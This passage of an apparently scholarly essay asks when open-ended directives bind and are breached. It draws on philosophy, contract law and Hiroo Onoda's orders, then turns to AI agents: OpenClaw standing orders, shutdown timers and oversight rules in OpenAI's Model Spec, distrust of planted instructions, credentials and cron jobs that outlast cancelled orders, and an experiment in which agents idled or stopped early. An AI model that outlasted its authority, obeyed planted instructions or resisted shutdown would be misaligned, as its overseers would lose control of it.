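Andreou thinks that a fault can exist at a moment even if it takes longer than a moment to commit. A person who has just turned on the oven is already making a cake, even if the kitchen burns down a minute later. Likewise, someone may already be frittering away her life on a particular day, and may count as irrational that day for that reason, even if she completes no irrational act within the day. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away one's life is more like killing someone, which requires that the person die, so if she reforms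 in time, she was never frittering her life away.

That may be right about a whole life, but neglect seems to work as Andreou describes. A gardener who ignores a garden all summer and rescues it in September still neglected it in July. If A is like this, the manager can say in the second year that the agent is neglecting the records, without knowing how things will end or when the neglect began.

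### What a manager can do with a breach that has no date

A manager who accepts this view can still record breaches of A, as long as each entry covers a period. An entry saying that the agent failed to archive the records between January 2020 and December 2029 can be true, even though no entry recording a breach on a single day in that decade would be true. The manager can also note a date by which the breach had become clear, but the breach did not begin on that date, and two careful managers might choose different dates.

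This makes some penalties unworkable. A daily fine for breach has no first day, unless the manager counts from a day when the breach was beyond doubt and ignores everything before it. During the borderline period, it makes more sense to ask the agent what it intends to do and what reason it has to think it will do it.

If the agent has no good answer, the manager can require an intermediate policy. Suppose there are 500 folders and the agent has archived none of them in a year. The manager might tell it to archive ten every Monday, which would finish the job in 50 weeks. Each missed Monday would then be a breach on a specific date, as with the weekly backup tests.

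The choice of ten folders and of Mondays is arbitrary, and the agent may point out that missing one Monday does no harm. But Paul asks how people can avoid delaying too much if each delay is permissible, and suggests that the best way may be to treat every lapse as a problem, even if a rule that strict has no other justification. Tenenbaum warns that strict policies have drawbacks too. A writer who never leaves home between nine and seven on Wednesdays gives up everything else he could have done in those hours. An agent that archived its ten folders every Monday without fail, even while the public page was down, would be keeping to its policy but neglecting C.

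## The view that a missing time limit is implied or can be supplied later

A manager who says "archive the 2019 records" may leave out the deadline because it seems obvious. If everyone knows that the records are being archived for auditors who arrive on 15 May, the agent can hardly claim in June that it was free to choose any day. On this view, few directives are as open-ended as their wording, because the purpose of the instruction, the setting or a later demand supplies the missing time limit. Instruction A can therefore bind the agent, and the agent can breach it on a particular date. Lawyers have worked out this idea in the most detail, because people often sign contracts that leave out a time.

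### A reasonable time

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on commerce that American states enact as their own law. Minnesota's version of section 2-309, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination*, requires shipment, delivery and any other action under a sales contract to take place within "a reasonable time" if the parties have not agreed on a time.

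How long a reasonable time is depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action, according to the official comment that the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section. Under the same comment, the parties may also have agreed on a definite time without stating it, through the customs of their trade or their earlier dealings. If the agent archived the 2017 and 2018 records within a month of each request, and the manager came to rely on that, a month may be part of what A means. Without such a history, the agent has a reasonable time, which will be longer for a warehouse of paper than for a single folder.

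These rules show how an undated obligation can work in practice, but they do not settle what A requires, because a manager's order to a clerk is not a sales contract.

The general rules of interpretation in the French Civil Code, as translated by the French Ministry of Justice, also support this view. Article 1188 puts the common intention of the parties above the literal meaning of their words. Under Article 1191, a court should read a term with two possible meanings in the way that gives it some effect rather than none. Reading A to let the agent put off the work forever comes close to giving it no effect. Someone who holds the deadline view could cite Article 1192, which bars interpretation of clear and unambiguous terms, but the two sides dispute whether A is clear.

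An implied reasonable time limit works well for E, the instruction to answer every refund request. If each request has its own reasonable time limit, the manager can name a customer the slow agent has wronged, such as one who has waited nine years.

F, to improve the documentation, lacks an amount as well as a date. Under Article 1166, if a contract does not settle the quality of what someone must provide, the quality must meet the parties' legitimate expectations, given usual practice and what the other side gives in return. Correcting one typo in return for a month's pay would fail that test. But Article 1163 requires that what someone owes be "determined or capable of being determined", for example from usage or previous dealings. If nothing of that kind shows how much improvement the manager wants, F may be too indefinite to create an obligation.

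B, to test the backups again and again without end, is different because the manager expressly ruled out an end, and an implied term should not contradict the words of the directive. But B does not specify how often to test, so a reasonable interval, perhaps a week, can fill that gap. The agent then has a reason to run a test this week, which B read literally did not give it.

### How a demand fixes the date

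Nobody can say exactly when a reasonable time ends, so a party who declares a breach as soon as it seems to have ended risks being wrong. The commercial code's comment therefore requires the party to give reasonable notification first. It also favours notice or negotiation to "reduce the uncertainty to certainty".

Suppose the manager gives A in January 2020 and neither side mentions it again until 1 March 2023, when the manager writes, "Please finish the archiving by 31 March." By analogy with the comment, what happens next depends on the agent's answer:

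- If the agent does not reply, its silence counts as agreement to the date, and it is in breach on 1 April if the records are still unarchived.
- If it objects that it needs until June, the manager can ask for assurances while they negotiate.
- If it insists on undue delay, or rejects a reasonable proposal, the manager may have a "flat breach" to record.

The manager can require an answer by proposing a date, without having to guess which date a judge would later consider reasonable. An unreasonably early demand does not put anyone in breach. If the manager had asked for the records an hour after giving A, under the comment that request would count as a wish, not a final position.

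French law also relies on notice. Under Article 1231, a creditor (anyone owed performance) can generally claim damages only after giving the debtor notice to perform within a reasonable time. Interest on a late payment runs from the notice, and an agreed penalty also requires notice. The daily fine for neglecting A had no first day when the breach belonged only to a stretch of years as a whole. Under a notice rule, the manager can give notice, allow a reasonable time and start the fine when that time runs out.

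The French rules on damages and penalties make an exception for permanent non-performance. If the 2019 records have burned, it is pointless for the manager to tell the agent to archive them by Friday, and the last-chance view better explains when the agent failed.

### Instructions that name no end

The commercial code also covers contracts for repeated performances that name no end date. Such a contract is valid for a reasonable time, but either party can end it at any time with reasonable notice, which should leave the other side time to find a substitute. If the parties have carried on for years, the reasonable time can continue indefinitely until one of them gives notice. No notice is needed if the contract ends because of an event the parties agreed on in advance.

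Article 5.1.8 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, similarly lets either party end a contract of indefinite length by giving reasonable advance notice (UNILEX, *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*).

French law goes further. Article 1210 prohibits perpetual undertakings, but its remedy is to let either party end the undertaking, as with any contract of indefinite length. Article 1211 lets each party end such a contract at any time, with the notice the contract requires or, if it requires none, reasonable notice. If B were a French contract, "without end" would not make it worthless, and the agent would have to keep testing until one side ended the contract with notice.

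A fixed term can also become indefinite. If the parties keep performing after a fixed-term contract expires, Articles 1214 and 1215 imply a new contract with the same content but no end date. A similar rule for directives would cover an agent that was told to follow an instruction until 30 June and was still following it in August with the manager's evident approval.

In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule on indefinite contracts to an agreement between two states. In 1953 New York and New Jersey, with the approval of Congress, created the Waterfront Commission to fight corruption at their shared port. Their agreement did not mention withdrawal or termination. About 70% of waterfront employees then worked on the New York side, but by 2018, according to New Jersey, more than 80% of the hours worked were on the New Jersey side. That year New Jersey passed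 a law to withdraw from the agreement, with 90 days' notice. New York objected, but the Court unanimously held that New Jersey could withdraw.

The Court reasoned that contract law, in 1953 as now, let either party end an agreement for continuing performance over an indefinite time. It also relied on the states' sovereignty and on their intent. Neither state had meant the commission to operate forever, so it was unlikely that each had given the other a perpetual veto over leaving. The Court did not extend the rule to agreements that set boundaries, divide water rights or transfer property. An agreement can also set its own terms for leaving. For example, one about the Delaware River allows a state to withdraw on its own only after 100 years.

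This ruling settles when an obligation can end, but not when someone has breached it. New Jersey had to take part in the commission until it withdrew, and it could withdraw without anyone first finding that it had breached a duty. The same is true of C. A manager can end the instruction to keep the page online by giving notice, but if the page went down in March, notice in May does not undo the breach.

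The legal rule also lets either side end the arrangement. A clerk can resign, but most managers would not accept that a clerk could stay in the job and end C by giving a month's notice.

### Whether an instruction lapses with its purpose

Termination by notice requires somebody to act. An instruction might instead end on its own once there is no longer any point in following it. Riedener and Schwind defend such a view about promises in *The Point of Promises*. They hold that a promise strengthens a reason the promisor already had and protects it against competing reasons. That reason, the point of the promise, must be a reason to act for the promisee's sake, and the promisor must have communicated it, though often only implicitly.

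What the promisor owes then depends on the promise's purpose as well as its words. Suppose Alice promises Brandon that she will be at the pub at eight so that they can have a drink together. If she arrives on time but leaves a minute later, she breaks her promise. Or suppose Leo promises a model ship to Karen, a fellow collector, who then loses all interest in models and wants it for firewood. Leo no longer has to give it to her.

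Riedener and Schwind do not discuss missing dates, but their account can supply one. On their account, the promisor must do what the communicated point of the promise favours, or something else that it clearly favours at least as much. If the communicated point of A is the audit on 15 May, nothing favours archiving the records on the 16th, so the purpose sets a deadline. If the auditors cancel in April, A lapses and the agent has not breached it.

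Private motives have no such effect. Alice may secretly hope to meet the bartender, but she still has to turn up if he is off sick. Likewise, if the manager had the audit in mind but never mentioned it, and the agent could not have inferred it from the context, cancelling the audit does not end A.

The account also helps to explain why the duty to pay a traffic fine continues after the deadline, while the duty to submit a conference paper does not. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, a father promises his children that he will give up smoking for the sake of his health, and then smokes at a party. He must still refrain afterwards, because doing so still serves the promise's purpose. Similarly, an agent that fails to archive records before an audit must still archive them afterwards if the manager also said that they were slowing down the shared drive.

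This is harder to apply to orders. A promisor normally communicates a reason, but a superior can give an order without one, and the recipient may have no way of knowing what would make the order pointless.

French law is also more cautious about letting obligations end on their own. Under Article 1186, a contract lapses if one of its essential elements disappears. But if an unforeseeable change only makes performance excessively onerous, Article 1195 lets the affected party ask to renegotiate, and that party must keep performing in the meantime. An agent that suspects D no longer serves its purpose could likewise ask the manager about it and keep seeking approval for every email until it gets an answer.

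### Obligations that the bound person can end

A promisee can release a promisor, and a manager can release an agent. Some obligations may also allow the person under them to end them. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, calls obligations that either side can end "commitments" and distinguishes them from promises, which only the promisee can end. For example, members of a political party owe it loyalty and deserve blame if they plot with its opponents, but they can end that obligation by telling the party that they are leaving.

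A member who leaves in the middle of a political battle may still wrong the others. On Molina's account, the remaining members can resent the decision and demand an explanation, but they can no longer demand the departing member's loyalty.

Hobbes's worry about duties that one can end at will also applies here, and Bernard Williams likewise held that nobody can escape an obligation once under it. Molina replies that an obligation's structure should depend on its purpose. A duty not to injure people would be useless if those under it could cancel it. But people also want to bind themselves to others without handing over control, and they can do that by making a commitment.

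Molina also suggests that contract law enforces an obligation only if exactly one party has the power to cancel it. That is hard to reconcile with contracts of indefinite length, which either party can end, although neither can avoid the notice period without the other's agreement.

If A were a commitment in this sense, the agent could end it by telling the manager that it would not archive the records, but not by forgetting about it, because the release takes effect only when the agent communicates it. Most managers would still think this gave the agent too much discretion, but a volunteer who offers to tidy an archive "at some point" may well have made a commitment of this kind.

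Vows look like the opposite case, because they seem to bind whatever happens. In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, Liberman defines a vow as a resolution with no excusing conditions except accident and impossibility. Someone who has only resolved not to drink for a month should resist temptation, but may accept a glass of champagne if refusing would deeply offend a friend's mother. If they had vowed not to drink, even that would not excuse them. She sees this as a puzzle about rationality, since circumstances and values can change in ways nobody foresees.

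Her solution is that a rational vow binds without exception, even when circumstances change, but only while the person keeps a certain role or identity. For example, a county clerk vows to uphold the law. If the law later requires her to issue marriage licences that she objects to on religious grounds, she can issue them, break her vow by refusing, or resign. If she resigns, she doesn't break the vow because it no longer applies to her, much as a ban on cycling on the pavement no longer applies to a cyclist who moves to the road.

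Liberman argues that this does not make vows too easy to escape, because people cannot or should not drop most roles on a whim. They also cannot escape a vow by redescribing their role. Someone who vowed to support their spouse and then fails to defend the spouse's cooking cannot claim to have become a spouse who is supportive about everything except cooking.

Liberman writes about what people rationally require of themselves, not what they owe to others, but the agent's role is still a plausible limit for D, the ban on emailing customers without approval. D can bind the agent without exception as long as the agent handles the company's correspondence. If the manager moves the agent to another department, D stops applying and has not been breached. But the agent could not end D by deciding for itself that its real role was now customer outreach.

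### Hiroo Onoda's orders

The Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. His superiors ordered him to obstruct the enemy and forbade him to surrender or kill himself. Japan surrendered in August 1945, but Onoda and three other soldiers stayed in the hills. Over the years they found leaflets, newspapers and messages from relatives with news that the war was over, but took them for enemy tricks. One soldier left in 1949, and the other two died in clashes in 1954 and 1972. The group killed as many as thirty islanders.

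In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda, who said he would stop only if a superior ordered him to. Suzuki went back to Japan and located Yoshimi Taniguchi, the major who had given Onoda his assignment and had since become a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi went to Lubang and read out an order relieving Onoda of his duties, and Onoda gave up his weapons.

If an order lapses with its purpose, Onoda's lapsed in 1945 or soon afterwards, because Japan had already lost the war he was meant to help it win. Riedener and Schwind would add that whether an order has lapsed depends on what the person owed performance could reasonably believe, given the evidence of the person who is bound. A commander with Onoda's evidence might reasonably have suspected a trick in the autumn of 1945. By the 1960s, that suspicion would have required a conspiracy theory too large to be reasonable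 even by their lenient standard. The order would therefore have lapsed for practical purposes at some point in between, though perhaps not on any exact day.

Alternatively, an order might end only when someone with authority ends it. Taken strictly, this theory would mean that nobody could have released Onoda in 1974, because the Japanese army had ceased to exist in 1945 and Taniguchi no longer commanded anyone. A more sensible version lets an order lapse when the authority behind it disappears, in which case Onoda's had lapsed decades earlier. Liberman's account of roles also implies that Onoda had stopped being an officer when the army ceased to exist. Taniguchi therefore could not validly release Onoda, but he gave him evidence that Onoda was willing to accept.

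Onoda's caution was understandable. A commander who expects the enemy to spread false news has good reason to tell soldiers to ignore it. If an order ended whenever a soldier became convinced it was pointless, a forged leaflet could end it. Onoda therefore needed a way to confirm that his order had ended, and his superiors had left him none that would still work after a defeat. An end date, like the automatic stop dates some hospitals put on medical orders, would have avoided the problem.

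### Who chooses between several possible limits

The setting may suggest several different deadlines. Suppose the manager mentioned the 15 May audit when giving A, a colleague complained that week that the shared drive was slow, and the storage contract comes up for renewal on 1 January. Riedener and Schwind allow a promise to have several communicated reasons, which together make up its point. If the audit is one of them, the agent has to finish by 15 May. But people can disagree about which reasons someone communicated, and Riedener and Schwind accept that they will then disagree about whether the promise still binds.

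Under Article 1190 in French law, a court reads an ambiguous negotiated contract in favour of the debtor, and an ambiguous standard-form contract against the party that proposed it. Both rules would favour the agent here, because the agent owes the work and the manager chose the words of A. The agent would have until the later date unless the manager gave notice of an earlier one.

An agent that infers its own time limits also gains discretion over when a directive binds it. It could decide that a reasonable time for A is four years, or that D lapsed when the person who wrote it left. It might be sincere and still prefer conclusions that save it work.

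Riedener and Schwind's standard limits this discretion, because the promisor's own opinion is not decisive. In their example, Rose promises to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul, then loses her faith. She still owes Sam her help, because he could reasonably go on believing that baptism is good for his child even after hearing all her arguments. Similarly, an agent may not drop D just because it has concluded that approvals waste time, if the manager could reasonably still want them.

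The law also restricts how a party may fill in missing terms. The commercial code lets the parties leave details of performance for one of them to specify. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, that party must act in good faith and within commercially reasonable limits, so that the choice does not surprise the other. In French law, a party with the power to set a price must give reasons for the amount if the other party challenges it.

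These restrictions help, but the agent still has to judge what the manager could reasonably want, and it can get that wrong. Onoda was sure he knew what his superiors wanted. If the agent can reach its manager, it does better to state the limit it has inferred and ask whether that is right. A message such as "I plan to archive the 2019 records by 30 April unless you need them sooner" would remove most of the doubt about A.

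### Limits that someone settles afterwards

Sometimes there is no hidden limit to infer, because the speaker had nothing in mind. Radulescu and Michaelson (2024), in *Against the Locutionary Thesis*, adapt an example from a novel by Viktor Pelevin. A commander named Chapaev promises his soldiers his "hand-deed" to raise their morale before a dangerous battle. As far as he knows, the word means nothing. The soldiers decide that it must be an old term for three acres of land. Three of them survive and ask for their land, and Chapaev considers himself bound and provides it.

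Radulescu and Michaelson think that Chapaev really did promise three acres, although he didn't have that amount in mind when he spoke. The soldiers thought they were working out what the word meant, not choosing their own reward. If he had instead promised whatever they asked for, within reason, then on the standard theory of promising they would have had to understand and accept that offer. They would then have had reason to hold out for six acres, or for four acres and a cow.

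The example concerns what Chapaev promised, not when he had to deliver it, but with some care it can be extended to time. Those to whom Chapaev owed something settled the content of his promise. With a directive, the manager is in their position, so the example gives more support to letting the manager say later what "archive" was to cover, or by when, than to letting the agent decide for itself. Even the manager's power would have limits, since the soldiers could presumably not have decided that a hand-deed was a palace.

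A deadline supplied later may already have passed. Chapaev could still hand over three acres after the soldiers settled on that number, but an agent told on 1 March that the records were due on 31 January can no longer meet the deadline. If missing such a deadline were enough for a breach, a manager could put any agent in breach at any time by picking a past date.

Under the law, the manager must give the agent a reasonable time after a demand before treating the delay as a breach. This is fair to the agent, but it also protects one that has done nothing for ten years. If the manager never mentioned A in that time, the commercial code's comment allows silence on both sides to count as extending the reasonable time, or even as abandoning the arrangement. The manager can set a deadline now, but may not be able to record a breach for the past ten years.

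The result is close to that of the deadline view, on which the agent breaches nothing until a stated date passes. But here the agent was already bound to act within a reasonable time, so the manager can set a date without its consent, and the agent cannot reply that any day will do. Someone still has to demand action, so if the manager has left the company and nobody has taken over the instruction, the agent could leave the records untouched for another ten years without receiving notice.

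## What it means to assign a standing directive to an AI agent

Unlike a human clerk, an AI agent built on a language model may not remember on Tuesday a standing directive it received on Monday. Developers usually build such agents to take a task, finish it and reset, according to *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). An instruction from one session has no effect on the next unless somebody has stored it. Whether a standing directive binds an AI agent therefore depends partly on where the directive is stored and what brings it back to the agent's attention.

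### How a directive survives from one session to the next

The simplest way to assign a standing directive is to write it in a text file that the surrounding software inserts at the start of every session. Developers can add wake-ups, which start the agent at a set time or after a set event, and a memory in which the agent stores notes.

OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, combines all of these. Its documentation calls standing directives "standing orders" and describes them as granting the agent "permanent operating authority". The owner writes them in a file named AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw inserts into every session along with several others, including a memory file. It does not insert files from subfolders, so an order saved in the wrong place may never reach the agent. For each programme of work, the owner specifies four things:

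- Scope: what the agent may do.
- Triggers: the time, event or condition that starts the work.
- Approval gates: what a person must sign off first.
- Escalation rules: when the agent must stop and ask for help.

In one of OpenClaw's sample standing orders, the agent compiles a status report every Friday at 4 p.m. It needs no approval for an ordinary report, but must consult a person if a data source is missing or a figure looks unusual. A scheduled task (a cron job) starts the agent at that time. Without such triggers, standing orders "become suggestions", according to the documentation.

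By Pruss's argument about B, the order alone does not give the agent a reason in any session to test that day. A cron job can supply the missing schedule, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to edit it.

None of the four fields is an end date or a review date. OpenClaw advises owners to read the logs weekly to check that the agent is following its orders, and to update the orders as their needs change. The weekly check can show that the agent has ignored an order, but not that the owner no longer needs it. Only one of the sample programmes sets a date for changing the agent's authority, and that change widens it. The owner must review every social media post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval.

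The samples are better for detecting delay. Under a monitoring programme, the agent must remind its owner of any pending task more than 24 hours old. If A were listed as pending, the owner would hear about it on the second day. The agent would not yet be in breach, but the owner could at least decide whether to set a deadline.

An agent's memory is less dependable than a file. Ding and colleagues note that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily, and that condensing memories can remove the exact date a later action needs. For example, "Archive the records by 30 June" might be stored only as "archive the records", which turns a directive with a deadline into an open-ended one.

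### Three readings of "validly assigned"

A directive to a person is valid if it gives that person a reason or an obligation, but it is much less clear what makes a directive to software valid.

The most literal answer is that the agent itself has an obligation. The best argument for this is that an agent can behave in ways that match two of Owens's three marks of obligation. It can archive the records simply because the manager told it to, and it can exclude competing considerations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits an agent from going beyond the scope it has agreed with the user, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. An agent that follows this rule treats the benefit as irrelevant.

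The third mark is that guilt and blame are fitting after a failure, but it is doubtful that they are fitting for a program. Defenders of the literal reading have to argue either that an obligation can exist without this mark or that guilt and blame are fitting for some AI agents. If they succeed, all the earlier puzzles apply to AI agents as they do to people. We would have to ask whether B gives the agent a reason to test today, whether the agent loses its obligation when the records burn, and whether its own schedule binds it.

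Alternatively, the directive is a specification that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The software meets it or fails it, as a bridge meets or fails a load standard, and we can apply it without deciding whether software can have reasons. For example, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. These tests work whether or not a model has any obligation to OpenAI.

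Some of the puzzles then disappear. The manager no longer has to ask whether B gives the agent a reason to test today, although a designer still has to choose a schedule. "Ought implies can" no longer matters either, since software that cannot meet a specification fails it. The first of the three conflicting claims about A, that the directive binds the agent, no longer applies. But the results about safety and liveness still apply in full because they concern behaviour rather than obligation, so nobody can establish from a log, however long, that the agent has failed A.

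The specification reading works less well when the wording leaves unclear what counts as success, as with F. OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. A tester checking whether a model has done so must work out what the manager meant before judging the software, which brings back the disputes over implied time limits.

On the remaining reading, the directive gives the agent authority, and the person or company that issued the directive is responsible for any breach. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) say the user or institution that delegates a task supplies both the objective and the legitimate authority. This fits what people do when something goes wrong. A customer who has waited nine years for a refund complains to the company, just as Owens's motorist complains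 to the officer who gave the order.

However, authority to archive the records does not require the agent to archive them. If failing to act breaches a duty, that duty must belong to the person or company. Under E, the company may owe each customer an answer within a reasonable time. Under A, the manager may owe the archiving to an auditor, or to nobody. If it is owed to nobody, the job is unfinished but no one has breached anything. Retiring the agent also no longer ends the chance to comply, since the company can assign the work to another agent. D is the simplest case, because the agent exceeds its authority as soon as it sends an unapproved email.

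On all three readings, the manager cannot tell from the wording of A when the failure occurred. Someone will ask for that date whether the manager wants to blame the agent, report a software fault or explain the delay to an auditor.

### What developers say about how long an instruction lasts

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gave its aim as helping models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's fixed root rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*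 explains that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI says an instruction stops applying if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if the model suspects it is a mistake. OpenAI does not list age alone as a reason. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, although the time between messages is one of the cues it should consider. So a manager who gave A as a user can end it with a later message, but a user cannot cancel D if a developer set it.

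An instruction can also still be in force when it is no longer in the text the model processes. OpenAI notes that when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software cuts parts of it, and the user may not know which parts remain.

The 2025 edition is stricter about agents that act on their own. It requires the user and agent to share an understanding of the agent's scope: which sub-goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Every scope must also include a "shutdown timer", after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. An OpenClaw order that grants permanent authority would not meet this requirement.

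A shutdown timer sets when the agent's authority ends, not when the work is due. An agent that has archived nothing when the timer runs out must therefore stop, but it has not breached A. The manager can then confirm a new scope, and will easily notice at that point that the folder is untouched.

The Model Spec also gives an example with a deadline, in which an agent booking a business trip to London proposes to spend no more than $4,000 and complete all reservations within 24 hours. The example is still in the October 2026 edition, according to the French news report *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* from Clubic.

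Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under the new edition of the Model Spec, a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and that preferences it has inferred never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. For example, an agent told to archive the 2019 records should not conclude that it has a standing directive to archive every year's records.

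If the user did give a lasting instruction, the model still has to judge what it covers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI says the model should ask whether the user intends an exception or would rather wait before deciding. It counts both placing the order without comment and refusing outright as violations. Clubic adds that if the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask. This resembles Riedener and Schwind's view that a promise extends only as far as its purpose, except that the model asks the user when the purpose is in doubt.

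A new root-level principle in OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, pause, replace or shut it down, and to raise any objections through legitimate channels, according to 日本時事新聞. An agent therefore can't refuse to shut down because its archiving is unfinished. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

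Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than rules, as Mowshowitz notes. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it explained in *Claude's new constitution* that if Claude's aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. This priority concerns people's ability to correct or stop Claude, and does not in itself determine how long a user's instruction lasts.

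### When a new session or model takes over

Suppose the manager wrote A in AGENTS.md three years ago without dating it. In every session, the agent reads it as though the manager had just written it. If a month is a reasonable time for the archiving, the agent seems to have a full month left each time, so it never concludes that the work is late. Ding and colleagues list provenance, which includes a stored item's source and timestamp, among six properties to examine in anything an agent keeps. If A had a date beside it, the agent could tell that the work is long overdue.

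Whether A binds the new session depends on the reading. If agents have obligations of their own, A could bind the new session even though the manager gave it to an earlier one, because an order can apply to whoever holds a post, as a night guard's instructions do. The new session would not be to blame for earlier delays. On the specification reading, the manager can treat the logs of all the sessions as one history and judge the whole system by it. If A confers authority, it covers the new session only if the manager meant to authorise whichever agent is running.

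That condition matters most when the owner changes the model. OpenClaw advises owners to start with narrow authority and expand it as they come to trust the agent. Suppose an owner reviews posts for 30 days, is satisfied, and switches to a different model on day 31. The file still grants standing approval, so the new model can publish without review from its first day, even though the owner's trust is based on the old model's posts.

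The same directive may also fall under different rules with a new model. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec requires each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore all others. The rule about limiting side effects was at root level in August 2026 but is now at user level, according to 日本時事新聞, so a user can explicitly override it. A standing directive that overrides this rule could therefore have more force with a newer model than with an older one.

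OpenAI has a clearer rule for sub-agents. The 2025 edition requires an agent that delegates work to ensure that its sub-agents keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including requests to stop. Mowshowitz reports that the new edition also bars a model from avoiding a restriction by delegating. It would make sense to treat successors the same way, so that a replacement inherits the limits and cancellations along with the work.

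What a successor inherits also depends on the kind of directive. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task, which may take many hours but ends when its one objective is resolved, from a long-lived setting, which outlasts any particular task. A successor taking over A needs to know which folders remain. One taking over C also needs the procedures for keeping the page online, and some of those may have stopped working since its predecessor recorded them.

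### Authority that outlasts the intention behind it

A task and the authority to carry it out can persist separately. Zhu and Cai treat delegated authority and persistence as independent dimensions, and warn that a resumable record of a task is not the same as durable authority. An agent may still have a perfect record of A after the manager has withdrawn its permission to open the archive, or its login may still work after the manager has cancelled A. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that provides access long after the user meant it to lapse.

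Ending a standing order can therefore take several steps. If an OpenClaw owner deletes the order to sort the inbox from AGENTS.md but forgets the cron job, the job still starts the agent at 8 a.m. on weekdays. The sample cron message includes instructions not only to follow the standing orders but also to check the mail, categorise each item and report to the owner, so the agent can carry on without the deleted order. Ding and colleagues argue that deleting a stored item should also remove whatever the system has derived from it. They find that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving such items than on governing or discarding them.

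In other cases, nobody has cancelled the directive, but its wording still covers an action the owner would no longer want. Clubic describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent has standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the agent must stop and check, because the new account may belong to a fraudster. The agent can notice this change because it appears on the invoice. But if the manager imposed D because of a lawsuit, and the lawsuit has since ended, nothing in the next customer email will show that it is over.

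A source that the agent is right to distrust may also tell it that the reason for a directive no longer applies. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in web pages, quoted text or tool outputs, since an attacker could have planted them. A memo in a shared folder that cancels the archiving therefore does not end A, just as the leaflets did not end Onoda's orders. Unlike Onoda, the agent can usually ask, but under the 2025 edition only the original user or developer can approve a change to an agent's scope, and that person may have left the company. A shutdown timer would still end the agent's authority in that case, even if no one remembered the directive.

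## How AI agents behave under instructions that have no end

Few experiments test what AI agents do with an instruction that has no end. Most last a day or less, and the researchers decide when to stop the run and score it. These experiments can show how agents fail, but not what an agent would do over three years with A, the instruction to archive the 2019 records. Measures of the length of task an agent can finish don't fill this gap. One measures the length, in human working time, of tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Zhu and Cai point out that this is a proxy for a task's complexity, not for how long anyone can safely leave the agent alone.

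The philosophical views concern what agents ought to do, so they predict the behaviour only of agents that reason as the views prescribe. They also help identify which failures would be breaches, and when.

### Stopping too early

The closest thing to an instruction without end is an experiment in which the agents had no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running for thirty hours, each alone on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A file described them as curious and easily bored, and the system prompt instructed them to keep doing whatever they wanted. They could never finish because there was no criterion for success.

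Despite having open-ended instructions, the agents often signalled that they were done and waited for a user to write, so the researchers had their software reply each time, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This kept the sessions going, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, which carried its experience into the next session.

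Cloos and colleagues give no figures for how much idling the restarts prevented, but some idling still occurred. In its seventeenth hour, one agent built a monument in the shape of a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the edge, and then answered several automatic replies with a single full stop.

The choice of model also seems to matter. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent more time resting or editing their files than the Opus agents did, although they also ran in a different coding assistant. The researchers gave five more Opus agents a shorter system prompt without the description of a curious character, and saw no clear difference in the range of things those agents did.

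This behavior is hard to call a breach, because an agent told to do whatever it wants may want to rest. The instruction sets an indeterminate end, as does F, the instruction to improve the documentation. The agents often described their pauses as deliberate breaks. On Tenenbaum's view, which fits the pattern best, any one pause is permissible, but an agent that rests all night has not carried on. Pruss's argument about endless backup tests also predicts that an agent that decides each turn separately will stop early. The hourly restart works like the schedule he recommended, except that someone other than the agent imposes it.

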